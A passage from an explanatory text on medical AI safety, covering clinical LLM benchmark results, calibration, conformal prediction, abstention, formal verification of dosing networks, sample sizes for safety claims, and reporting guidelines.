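*Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (UVA Research News, October 2026), from the University of Virginia, described another test, MedGuard. The study, published in *Communications Medicine*, tested 16 models with 1,000 questions on fairness, privacy, resilience, robustness and truthfulness. Some questions contained a misspelling or a false claim that the model should have corrected. The models scored consistently lower on these questions than on tests of medical knowledge.

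The models did worst on race equity. The researchers wrote sets of cases that differed only in the patient's demographic details, then asked the models to predict the patient's risk of death or healthcare costs. A model passed if its prediction stayed the same. The average score for race was 0.11 out of 1, and no model scored above 0.5.

This is a strict test, and a changed prediction is not always wrong. Women live longer than men on average, for instance, so sex can be relevant to the risk of death. Some of the 16 models are probably old, because Yang, Castro and colleagues had already reported results for 11 models in *Ensuring Safety and Trust* in November 2024. But *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, found a similar weakness in six leading models of 2025, including GPT-5. The models changed their answers after trivial changes to the prompt. They also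 often answered questions about medical images correctly without the images, which suggests that they relied on shortcuts in the wording.

### Harmful advice and missing advice

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured how much harm could result if a doctor followed a model's advice to the letter and did nothing else. Its 100 cases were based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, with the details altered to protect patients. Three physicians rated each of the 4,249 possible actions across the cases, from clearly harmful to clearly necessary. A program then compared each model's plan with these ratings. For a simple urinary infection, prescribing opioids would be an error of commission, and failing to prescribe an antibiotic would be an error of omission.

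The team tested 20 general language models and four clinical tools that search medical references before answering. The advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The clinical tools did best. However, EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that when researchers at NYU Langone compared two such tools with three general models, the general models did better.

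The omissions complicate the case for having models answer "I don't know". Wu and colleagues calculated that doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher share than for any model's advice. A model that always replied "I don't know" would never invent a fact, but its advice would be no better than doing nothing. The harm from abstaining depends on whether the doctor then asks a specialist or gives up.

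Wu and colleagues caution that their percentages are not rates of harm to real patients. The grading program was very strict and often counted an action as missing if the model implied it without stating it. A doctor would also normally add obvious steps that a model left out.

Models make errors in more routine writing too. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, cites an evaluation in which programs that turn a consultation into a clinical note introduced errors in 70% of notes, counting minor errors as well as serious ones. In another evaluation, 7.1% of the replies that models drafted to patients' messages posed a severe risk of harm.

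### Comparisons with physicians

These error rates don't show whether a doctor would have done better. Wu and colleagues tested this with 101 US physicians in general practice, internal medicine and emergency medicine. Each physician wrote plans for six of the cases given to the models: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The researchers balanced the order across the group and gave the physicians nearly the same instructions as the models.

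The physicians did better with access to AI but still scored below many of the AI systems working alone. They often left out good recommendations from GPT-5.4. If they had added all of its recommendations to their plans, the combined plans would have outscored both their actual plans and GPT-5.4, so the physicians and the model made partly different mistakes.

The scoring method matters here. It combines precision, the share of recommended actions that were appropriate, with recall, the share of appropriate actions that the plan included. Serious errors count for more in both. The combined score, called F1, is:

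F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a physician writes a short plan with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5, and a model writes a fuller one with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.7. The physician scores 0.64 and the model 0.75, even though a larger share of the model's recommendations were wrong. Physicians used to writing brief notes may lose points this way. Still, rewarding completeness is reasonable, because the cases came from doctors who needed advice, and missing a necessary test can hurt a patient as much as ordering a harmful drug.

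Physicians also scored lower than several models on *HealthBench Professional*, an OpenAI test built from tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT. Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional* (2026) lists physicians' written answers at 43.7, GPT-5.4 at 48.1 and ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version adapted for medical work, at 59. Wizwand's *Clinical Reasoning on HealthBench Professional (525 cases)* lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 47 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 43.8.

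OpenAI designed this test and used one of its own models to grade the answers, so the 15-point lead of ChatGPT for Clinicians needs independent confirmation. Automatic grading can also be unreliable. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study in which language models scoring the same answers agreed barely more than they would by chance. Wu and colleagues used their grader for an easier task, matching a plan to a list of actions that physicians had already rated, and it agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. OpenAI's models still scored highest when models from Anthropic and Google did the grading. The NOHARM comparison is therefore better evidence than OpenAI's test that models can match or beat generalist physicians on written cases.

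MedGuard gave the opposite result. Five medical professionals answered 200 of its questions and on average beat the four models chosen for comparison, especially on fairness and resistance to manipulation. Physicians may be better in these areas than at listing every appropriate test and treatment, but the models may also have been weaker than those in the NOHARM study.

### Advice on emergencies

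Patients often ask a chatbot how soon they need to see a doctor. In early 2026, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service for the public, on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. The service underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies and overestimated the urgency of 65% of non-urgent cases, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, a summary for family doctors.

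Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, traced the first figure to only four cases, two of asthma and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Each case had 16 versions, and ChatGPT Health underrated the urgency of 33 of the 64. Because versions of the same case are not independent, a problem with one case could move the figure by up to 25 percentage points.

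In the original test, the chatbot also had to choose one of four letters and could not ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the same four cases in different formats.

| Format of the question and answer | Emergencies underrated |
|---|---|
| Original wording, answer by letter | 17% |
| Patient's own style, answer in free text | 50% |
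| Patient's own style, answer by letter | 21% |

In every emergency counted as underrated in the free-text row, the model had recommended getting care the same day. The scale had no option between "emergency department now" and "within 24–48 hours", so the graders chose the second, which makes free text look much worse. Many free-text answers also told the patient to go to the emergency department if a certain sign was present, a condition that doesn't fit in a single-letter answer.

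In a separate experiment with one asthma case, the effect was reversed. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care all 25 times when it answered in free text and none of the 25 times when it answered by choosing a letter. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots in general miss emergencies. However, Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health itself, and their results do not show that it is safe.

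### Members of the public using a chatbot

All of these tests give the model a complete description of the case, whereas patients have to decide what to mention and then work out what the answer means for them. To measure how much this matters, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people ten medical scenarios and asked what condition might be responsible and what to do about it. Some participants used one of three language models, chosen at random, and the rest used whatever source they preferred.

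| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than those without one. The models could name the right condition when they had the whole scenario, but people using them did so much less often. A developer who tested only the model would have greatly overestimated its benefit to the public.

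The three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, are now old. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details and making the important advice stand out, but higher scores on complete written cases cannot show whether they are.

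## Attaching an error bound to a prediction

Even a model that scores well on written tests gives its user no reliable figure for how wrong the next answer could be. Developers have four main ways to supply one. They can correct the model's probabilities, replace its single answer with a set of possible answers, let it pass difficult cases to a person, or prove that its output always stays within certain limits. Each method requires either another group of patients with known diagnoses or a written statement of which outputs are acceptable, neither of which the trained network contains.

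### Recalibration

Neural networks often give probabilities that are too high. Developers correct them with a rule that converts each of the trained model's probabilities into a new one. They derive this rule by running the model on patients with known diagnoses who were not in the training data.

The simplest rule sorts patients into groups by the model's probability. If the model gave about 90% to 1,000 patients and only 700 of them were ill, the program replaces 90% with 70% from then on. Another common rule, temperature scaling, uses a single number T for everyone. A yes-or-no network first calculates a score s and then turns it into a probability:

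p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Temperature scaling replaces the score s with s/T, and the developers choose the T that gives the lowest loss on the held-out patients. With T = 2, a score of 4 gives 88% instead of 98%.

Sorting patients into groups has a guarantee if the developers fix the groups in advance, because Hoeffding's inequality then limits the error in each group's frequency of illness, just as it limits the error in an accuracy measured on a test set. Temperature scaling has no such guarantee, because there may be no single T that suits all patients.

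Temperature scaling can also help less than one would expect. *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models* (2026) reports results for networks that classify images of the retina. For one network, temperature scaling improved calibration slightly, reducing the average gap between probabilities and observed frequencies from 15.4 to 12.9 percentage points. But the probabilities moved further from the actual outcomes. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the two, rose from 0.58 to 0.65.

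A perfectly calibrated model can be useless. If 20% of a clinic's patients have a disease, a program that gives every patient a probability of 20% is perfectly calibrated, even though it ignores their records. A better model might still give 20% to a group of 1,000 patients, half of whom have a risk of 5% and half a risk of 35%. That figure is the correct average for the group, but it is too high for half the patients and too low for the rest.

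Distribution shift also invalidates the correction. If the disease becomes rarer among the patients for whom the model predicts a 90% probability, the corrected figure of 70% will be too high until someone collects new data and repeats the procedure.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers, or a range of numbers, and guarantees how often it contains the truth. It works with any trained model and needs a group of calibration cases, which are patients with known outcomes whom the developers kept out of training. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a common version called split conformal prediction. For a network that grades eye disease from photographs, with 99 calibration cases and a target of at most 10% errors, the steps are:

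1. Run the network on each calibration photograph and note the probability it gives to the correct grade.
2. Subtract that probability from 1. The resulting score is high when the network did badly.
3. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the cutoff.
4. For a new patient, calculate the score of every possible grade in the same way, and return all the grades whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

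If the cutoff is 0.85, the program returns every grade with a probability of at least 15%. For example, if the network gives a photograph 55% for moderate disease, 30% for severe disease and 5% for each of the three other grades, the program returns "moderate or severe". When the network predicts a number, the score is the size of the error. If the network predicts that a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure by 12 mmHg, and the 90th smallest error among the calibration cases was 4 mmHg, the program returns a range of 8 to 16 mmHg.

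The guarantee is:

P(the set contains the correct answer) ≥ 90%

The 90% guarantee comes from ranking the new patient's score for the correct grade together with the 99 calibration scores, from smallest to largest. If the new patient is a case like the others, this score is equally likely to occupy any of the 100 places. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case it is no higher than the cutoff and the set includes the correct grade. For n calibration cases, the cutoff is the calibration score at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With fewer than nine cases that position does not exist, and the program has to return every possible answer.

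The argument assumes only that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that the 100 patients were equally likely to arrive in any order. Random draws from one population meet this condition, but patients from another hospital or a later year may not.

The guarantee holds even for a bad network, because the count uses no property of the network. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a comparison of methods for retinal screening, includes a network whose unadjusted sets almost never contained the right answer. Conformal prediction brought its coverage, the share of sets that contain the right answer, close to the target. A bad network produces larger sets, and *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models* found that more accurate networks tended to produce smaller ones. Coverage means little without the size of the sets, because a program that returned all five grades for every patient would have 100%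 coverage and be useless.

*Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* (Hagos, Suutala and colleagues, 2026) reports both figures for cervical smears from a hospital in rural Kenya. The networks classified small images of cells as normal, low-grade changes, high-grade changes or artefact. With a 90% target, the method described above returned 1.3 to 1.5 categories on average, depending on the network, but its coverage on 438 test images was only 81% to 86%. One possible reason is that the test images were not quite exchangeable with the calibration images, since high-grade changes made up 9% of the test images and under 4% of the calibration images. A more cautious method, which adds categories from the most likely down until their total probability passes a cutoff, reached 91% to 94% coverage with 1.7 to 1.9 categories.

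Four experts had also labelled each test image, and the sets matched their combined labels exactly only about a third of the time. The experts disagreed with one another a good deal, which makes an exact match a hard test. Hagos and colleagues warn that the extra categories could mislead clinicians. That is a fair warning about how to read a set, but the guarantee covers only whether the set contains the right answer.

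### The averages behind the 90%

The guarantee is an average over patients, so it can hide a group for whom the sets are often wrong. Suppose coverage is 92% in a group that makes up 95% of patients and 52% in the remaining 5%. Overall coverage is then:

0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 52% = 90%

The method has kept to its target, although its sets omit the right answer for almost half of the smaller group.

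Real data show milder versions of this. *Robust Prediction-Reliability Assessment in Biomedical Sensing and Classification Under Data Scarcity* tested the split method on 4,900 chest X-ray images, some of which showed pneumonia. Coverage was 90.0% overall, but 84.2% in one class and 92.0% in the other. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2026) reports coverage of only 60% on ambiguous images of organs and calls this a critical failure. That figure is based on only four errors among the ten images, out of 17,778, to which the standard method gave more than one label. The paper's modified method reached at least 90% coverage on difficult images, with an average of 1.09 labels per set.

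The 90% is also an average over all the calibration groups that the developers might have drawn. With only ten calibration cases, the cutoff is the highest of the ten scores, so true coverage falls below 85% whenever all ten cases come from the 85% of patients with the lowest scores. The chance of that is 0.85^10, or about 20%. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with images of colon tissue in which 19% of the ten-case calibration groups gave a coverage below 85%. With 200 cases, the shortfall disappeared.

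A hospital normally calibrates once and then uses the same cutoff for every patient, so an unrepresentative calibration group affects all of them. Kladny and colleagues conclude that it is misleading to advertise the guarantee as valid for calibration groups of any size. They are right about small groups. By the same kind of calculation, the risk of coverage below 85% is about 6% with 99 cases, and with 1,000 cases coverage will nearly always be within three percentage points of the target. The problem is therefore serious mainly for rare diseases, where a hospital can't collect that many cases.

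### Why the guarantee cannot cover each patient

Collecting more cases does not turn the average into a guarantee for the individual. A patient would like 90% coverage among people with exactly the same data x:

P(the set contains the correct answer, given the data x) ≥ 90%

Vladimir Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that no useful method can achieve this for every possible population. Barber and colleagues explain that if the data include continuous measurements, any method that did so would return ranges that are infinitely long on average.

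The blood pressure example shows why. Suppose the method returns a range of 8 to 16 mmHg for a patient with the data x. Suppose also that a second population is identical to the first, except that the drug lowers blood pressure by 40 mmHg in people whose data are extremely close to x. If "extremely close" is narrow enough, the sample will almost certainly contain none of these people, so the method has the same data and still returns 8 to 16. To be right in both populations, the range would have to include 40 as well. The same argument applies to any other number, so the range would have to include them all. This is the same kind of narrow spike that makes worst-case learning require so much data.

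Barber and colleagues also examined the weaker requirement of coverage for every group of patients above a certain size, however anyone defines the group. Aiming for 99.5% coverage overall is an easy way to ensure 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 5% of patients. Even if all the errors, 0.5% of patients, fell within a single group of 5%, they would affect only a tenth of it. But sets that have to be right 99.5% of the time are usually very large, and Barber and colleagues proved that a method that has to work for every population can do essentially no better.

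These proofs apply to methods that assume nothing about the population. If a method assumes that similar patients have similar outcomes, its coverage for each patient can approach the target as the sample grows, but only if the assumption is true. The proofs also do not apply when records contain only variables with a few possible values, such as sex and smoking status, because many patients then share each combination. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) cites similar limits on estimating the average outcome of patients with the same data. A patient's risk is an average of this kind, so a recalibrated probability can't come with an assumption-free guarantee for the individual either.

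### Calibrating for groups and for new hospitals

Developers can achieve coverage for particular groups by choosing the groups in advance and running the procedure separately for each, with its own calibration cases and cutoff. Ten age groups with 99 calibration cases each would need 990 cases. Groups the developers leave out get no guarantee of their own. *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026) cites a study of skin images in which separate calibration maintained coverage across demographic groups. If groups overlap, as women, smokers and people over 70 do, the program can calculate a cutoff for each and apply the highest one among the patient's groups. Barber and colleagues proved that a version of this works, and that the sets stay reasonably small if the list of groups is simple enough for the amount of data.

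Calibration by group does not help when the patients or the cameras change. Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*, measured how much coverage is lost. They trained networks on 2,930 photographs collected by an Indian eye hospital, calibrated them on 366 more, and tested them on another 366 and on 455 photographs from a different Indian clinic. The networks chose among five grades, from no disease to the most advanced. These are the results for one network with a 90% target:

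| Method | Coverage, same source | Grades per set | Coverage, other clinic | Grades per set | Coverage of severe cases, other clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every grade above a fixed probability | 90.5% | 1.20 | 65.7% | 1.39 | 30.2% |
| Most likely grades up to a total probability | 92.8% | 1.36 | 71.0% | 1.65 | 43.1% |
| Neighbouring grades only | 94.0% | 1.51 | 76.6% | 1.87 | 71.0% |

With the simplest method, the sets omitted the correct grade for 70% of the patients with severe disease at the other clinic. A doctor there would have had little warning, because the sets were hardly larger than before. Severe disease was also more common there, appearing in 18% of photographs compared with about 5% in the training data.

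The method in the last row returns an unbroken range of grades. It did better on severe cases because "severe" is the second-highest grade, and a range that extends to either side of it usually includes it. It did no better on the highest grade. Only 84 photographs showed severe disease, so the percentages in the last column are imprecise, but coverage also fell on a third collection of 1,744 photographs. The usual measure of calibration error did not reliably rise when coverage fell, so a developer watching only that measure could have missed the problem.

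One possible correction gives more weight to the calibration cases that most resemble the new patients. The guarantee then holds only if the weights are right and patients with the same data have the same outcomes as before. In *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, a study of pancreatic cancer, coverage in a new group of patients was 84.7% with or without weighting, below the target of 95%.

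A more reliable remedy is to recalibrate on new cases from the place of use. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* calibrated its networks, which identify types of blood cell, on 1,000 labelled images from an outside collection and tested them on another 1,000. Coverage was 90.2%, against a target of 90%. A laboratory would need to repeat the labelling and calibration whenever its equipment or patients changed substantially.

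### Abstention

A model can also decline to answer the cases on which it is least confident. The developers choose a threshold, and the program answers when the model's confidence is above it and otherwise refers the patient to a doctor. An invented example with 1,000 patients shows the trade:

| Confidence required | Patients answered | Errors among them | Error rate | Patients referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
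| None | 1,000 | 80 | 8% | 0 |
| 80% | 800 | 24 | 3% | 200 |
| 95% | 500 | 5 | 1% | 500 |

A lower error rate costs more of the doctors' time, and the doctors receive the hardest cases.

*A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Multimodal Biomedical Machine Learning* points out that the rule carries no guarantee by itself. Developers can get one by fixing the threshold and then measuring the error rate on new test patients, as they would for a model that makes a prediction for every patient.

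The guarantee no longer holds if the patients or records change, and the model's confidence may then rise when it should fall. *PANDA* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of naive Bayes, a simple method that treats every finding as independent evidence. If half of all patients are ill and a certain finding is nine times as common among them as among healthy people, the finding, recorded once, gives a 90% probability of illness. If a new records system stores the same finding three times under different names, the model counts it three times and calculates a probability of 99.9%. A program that answers only when the probability is at least 95% would have referred this patient under the old system but would answer under the new one.

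A low overall error rate can conceal a high one among the sick. If 2% of patients have a disease, a program that calls everyone healthy is wrong only 2% of the time but misses every sick patient. *Classification with Abstention under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (Kalan, Deng and Hamidi, 2026) therefore sets a separate error limit for each class, for example 5% of healthy patients and 5% of ill ones. The method trains two rules together. One picks out patients who could be healthy and must include at least 95% of those who are. The other does the same for illness. If only one rule accepts a patient, the program gives that answer, and if both do, it abstains. The rules are trained to overlap as little as possible.

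They tested the method on measurements from 310 people with normal or diseased spines. Over ten random splits of the data, the error rates averaged 4.7% in one class and 5.4% in the other, and the program abstained on 26% of patients. An older method with similar error rates abstained on 35%. Each test group had only 93 people, so the error rates varied considerably between splits. The theory allows for this variation because it guarantees each limit only to within a margin, which shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of patients in that class.

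The limits count errors as a share of everyone in the class, including the people the program refers, so the error rate among the rest can exceed the limit. Suppose that, of 100 ill patients, the program refers 40, classifies 55 as ill and classifies five as healthy. It has kept to the 5% limit, but it was wrong about five of the 60 ill patients it did not refer, or 8.3%.

The blood cell classifier is designed to send a cell to a pathologist if its conformal set is empty or contains more than one type. With a 95% target, 6.4% of the sets for the 1,000 outside test images contained two or more types, and 54 sets lacked the correct type. The pathologist would still see any of those 54 that were empty or contained several types, but a set with a single wrong type would pass as a confident answer. The figures come from stored images, so they do not show how the system would perform in a working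 laboratory. According to *Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction*, declining to predict on unusual cases is still not a standard part of building a model.

### Formal verification

For an unsupervised dose, neither a 95% coverage nor a 1% error rate is good enough, because one large error can kill. Formal verification can supply a limit on the worst case. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) defines the task as deciding whether a statement of this form is true of a network f:

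for every input x, if x meets condition P, then f(x) meets condition Q

A program called a verifier takes the network and the two conditions. It either finds an input that breaks the rule or proves that none exists.

A verifier can cover infinitely many inputs because it works with ranges. Suppose a unit computes 2a − b, and both a and b are between 0 and 1. The result must be between −1 and 2. ReLU then replaces negative values with zero, so the output is between 0 and 2. The verifier computes such ranges layer by layer through the network. The final range is often too wide to prove anything, so verifiers also split the problem into smaller cases.

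Vancomycin, an antibiotic for severe infections, is a natural candidate for this approach because too little fails to cure the infection and too much damages the kidneys. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to choose a dose every 12 hours from the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. They wanted to prove that the concentration never exceeds a toxic limit, however long the treatment lasts. Verifiers can't check an unlimited series of doses, so they divided the proof into two parts.

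The part for the verifier concerns a single dose. If c is the current concentration and K is the highest rise that one unit of the drug causes, the rule is:

c + K × dose ≤ toxic limit

For example, if the limit is 20, the current concentration is 14 and each 100 mg adds at most 1, the network's dose must not exceed 600 mg. The verifier checks the rule for every concentration from zero to the limit, every age from 18 to 89, every weight from 50 to 100 kg, and similar ranges of temperature and blood count.

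The other part extends the result to any number of doses by induction, the method used to prove a sorting program correct. Suppose the concentration has stayed within the limit up to the next dose. The doses are far enough apart that the contribution of all earlier ones has passed its peak and can only fall. The new dose adds no more than the gap between the current concentration and the limit. The concentration therefore stays within the limit until the following dose, when the same argument applies. A proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a mathematical argument, confirmed this part.

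The proof applies to equations that describe a body, and a real patient may not follow them. Sirman and colleagues treat the body as a single container with fixed rates of absorption and elimination. If a patient's kidneys clear the drug more slowly than in the equations, the real concentration can exceed the limit. The equations also describe a drug that is swallowed, but doctors treating severe infections give vancomycin into a vein because the gut absorbs very little of it. The proof also doesn't show that the treatment works. A network that gave almost no vancomycin to anyone would satisfy the rule, and the researchers did not evaluate how well their network chooses doses. They also note that an error in the verifier could invalidate the result.

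Insulin pumps pose a similar problem. *Automated Synthesis of Safe Digital Controllers for Sampled-Data Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2019) requires blood glucose to stay between 4 and 16 mmol/L. The upper limit is generous because a moderate rise after a meal is much less dangerous than a fall below 4. *Glycemic Safety Tube* (Singh and Basu, 2026) presents a control method that provably keeps glucose within a safe range, but the guarantee holds only if meals and estimation errors stay within stated bounds.

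Engineers can also put the protection outside the network. In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), a simple fallback takes over from a neural controller when necessary and switches off the pump, because the pump cannot remove insulin the patient has already received. In 1,000 simulated runs, the original network drove glucose into an unrecoverable state every time, and the retrained network never did, though these tests don't prove that it never will. *GlucOS* (2024) separates the learned part of an insulin system from the software that delivers the dose, and proves only the delivery software correct. For the insulin program that occasionally gives 50 units too many, a proved upper limit on each dose would prevent the worst outcome even if nobody could verify the network.

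### Why nobody can prove that a network detects cancer

All of these proofs start from a condition that someone could write down, such as a maximum concentration or a range of glucose levels. No one can define "detects cancer" or "has pneumonia" that way in terms of pixels. If someone could, the hospital could use the definition directly and would not need the network. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) makes this point about learned systems in general, and *Generate and Verify* (2020) finds that most properties we would want from a network that interprets images cannot be formally specified.

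Verifiers usually prove that an image classifier's answer for a particular image stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount, even when the changes are deliberately chosen to alter the answer. But *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) notes that such a proof covers only a tiny region around one image, and the next patient's scan will almost certainly lie outside it. The proof also does not show that the answer is right. If the network misses a tumour, the verifier may prove that it misses the tumour in every slightly altered copy of the scan.

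*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes using a second network in place of the missing definition. For a self-driving car, the second network would recognise stop signs, and the verifier would check that the driving network brakes whenever the second network detects one. For cancer, this could show at most that the two networks give matching results, and both might miss the same tumours.

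*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) suggests specifying the behaviour of the whole system and leaving the learned part unspecified. For instance, a car should keep a minimum distance from every object, whatever its vision network reports. Similarly, a hospital could require a doctor's approval before any patient whom the software rates as low-risk goes home. Engineers could prove that the software enforces this rule, but the proof would not bound the number of cancers that the network and the doctor both miss.

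## Testing on new patients before and after release

A hospital can count the cancers that a network and a doctor both miss, but nobody can prove in advance how many there will be. Developers and hospitals test a model in up to four steps, starting with stored records and moving towards the patients it will be used on.

| Step | Patients | Failures it can detect | Failures it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
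| Internal test | Held back from the training data | Memorising the training set | Shortcuts that also work on the test patients |
| External validation | From other hospitals or later years | Shortcuts and shifts that matter there | Problems peculiar to the hospital that will use the model |
| Silent running | The hospital's current patients, with the output hidden from staff | Faulty data feeds, local differences, too many alerts | Effects of the output on what staff do |
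| Monitoring in use | Everyone the model is used on | Changes after release | Errors that never come to light |

An internal test would not have exposed the asthma rule or the reliance on surgical ink. External validation can reveal a shortcut, but only if the new hospital has different practices. If dermatologists everywhere marked suspicious lesions before photographing them, a network that relied on ink would do well at every hospital until someone used it on unmarked skin. External validation may also come late. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the Epic Sepsis Model before the Michigan team published its disappointing results.

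In silent running, the hospital connects the model to its live records and stores the predictions without showing them to anyone. Staff later compare them with what happened to the patients. This catches faults that stored data can hide. For example, a stored record may list a blood test under the time a nurse took the sample, even though the result arrived an hour later. A model tested on such records can use a result before it was available, while a model running live gets only results that have arrived. Silent running also exposes mismatched units. Some laboratories report creatinine in milligrams per decilitre and others in micromoles per litre, which gives a number about 88 times as large for the same sample.

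Hospitals may lack the means to test AI systems well. Robert Califf, then commissioner of the FDA, said he did not believe any US health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use, according to KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money*. Researchers at Yale compared six systems that warn of rapid deterioration in patients and found huge differences between them, but the comparison took a supercomputer several days.

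A simpler check uses only the local frequency of the disease. The American College of Radiology's *ACR-Backed Lung Cancer Research Bill Sent to President* mentions an online calculator that predicts how a commercial product will behave at a given disease prevalence. A hospital can use it to find out whether to expect mostly false alarms. Finding out whether the product's sensitivity and specificity are the same on local patients takes a local test.

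### How many cases a safety claim needs

Suppose a model makes a serious error in a share p of cases, and the test cases are independent random draws from the patients it will serve. The chance that a test of n cases contains no serious error is:

(1 − p)^n

If p is 1%, the chance of 300 cases without a serious error is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A clean test of that size would therefore be surprising if the true rate were 1% or more. To find the limit for any n at the usual 95% confidence level, we set the expression equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

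n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Claim about the rate of serious errors | Cases needed, all without a serious error | Patients needed if the claim concerns a subgroup of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 in 100 | 300 | 30,000 |
| Under 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| Under 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3,000,000 |

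The numbers in the last column are a hundred times larger because a random sample of 30,000 patients includes only about 300 from the subgroup. Developers can avoid this by recruiting directly from the subgroup, but for a rare disease there may not be 30,000 patients to recruit.

Measuring how often a model misses a disease can take many patients, because only those who have the disease count. If five in every 1,000 people at a screening clinic have cancer, a test on 60,000 people would include only 300 with cancer. Testers also have to follow up the people the model classified as healthy to find out which of them had cancer.

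A single serious error raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n. After one such error in 30,000 cases, the developers could claim only that the rate was below about 1 in 6,300. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, they would have needed no more than one error in about 47,000 cases.

The rule of three requires 30,000 cases to support a claim of at most 1 error in 10,000. Hoeffding's inequality, a more general guarantee, would require about 150 million because it doesn't use the fact that the test found no errors. Even 30,000 cases are too many for most medical tests. If an expert needs five minutes to check each output, checking them all takes 2,500 hours.

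The insulin program that sets one dose in 1,000 dangerously high would make no such error in 74% of 300-dose tests and 37% of 1,000-dose tests. Even if a larger test showed that the rate was below 1 in 10,000, a group of hospitals giving a million doses a year could give up to 100 dangerous ones. For errors this rare and serious, a hospital needs a safeguard that does not depend on counting them, such as a proof that no dose can exceed a set limit.

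The rule also fails when the cases are not independent, as with the ChatGPT Health answers that came from only four emergencies. The count applies only to one version of a model, so developers have to start counting again after retraining it.

### What researchers have to report

A hospital choosing a model usually starts with published tests, which it can use only if the researchers describe them fully. TRIPOD+AI, one of three sets of guidelines for doing so, was published in 2024. It is a checklist of 27 items for articles about clinical prediction models, whether regressions or neural networks. Researchers who follow it state where and when they collected the data, how they defined the outcome, why they chose that number of patients and how they dealt with missing values. They also report the model's performance and the uncertainty in each figure. A reader of such an article about Epic's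 first sepsis model would have known that its developers used billing codes to define sepsis.

PROBAST+AI (2025) is for people who appraise models. It has separate questions about how researchers built a model and how they tested it, covering four areas: the patients and data sources, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. Appraisers check, for example, whether the model relied on information that would not be available at the time of prediction. They then judge how biased the results may be and whether those results apply to the patients of interest.

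TRIPOD-LLM (2025) adapts the reporting checklist to language models. Researchers who follow it report the exact version of the model, the prompts they used and how people or programs graded the answers. The version matters because a company can replace the model behind a product while keeping the product's name.

None of these guidelines sets a minimum accuracy. An article can satisfy every item and describe a model that no hospital should use.

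A good result, even when fully reported, describes only one place and period. In a 2023 article, *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Ben Van Calster, Ewout Steyerberg and two colleagues argue that a model's performance varies because patients and measurement methods differ between hospitals and change over time. No single study, however large, can therefore validate a model permanently.

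Suppose a model's AUC averages 0.80 across many hospitals, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between them. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 95% of hospitals have an AUC between 0.70 and 0.90. Testing more patients at the hospitals already studied makes their AUCs more precise, but the AUC at a new hospital could still be anywhere in that range. To estimate the range better, researchers have to test the model at more hospitals, and a hospital that wants to know its own AUC has to test the model on its own patients.

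Validation shows how a model performed when it was tested, though people often use the word "validated" as if it described a permanent property of the model. A hospital can still reasonably use a model based on good local results from last year, as long as it checks whether they still hold.

### Changes after release

Drift is distribution shift that happens after a model goes into use. It can be gradual, as when a population ages, or sudden, as when a hospital switches laboratories.

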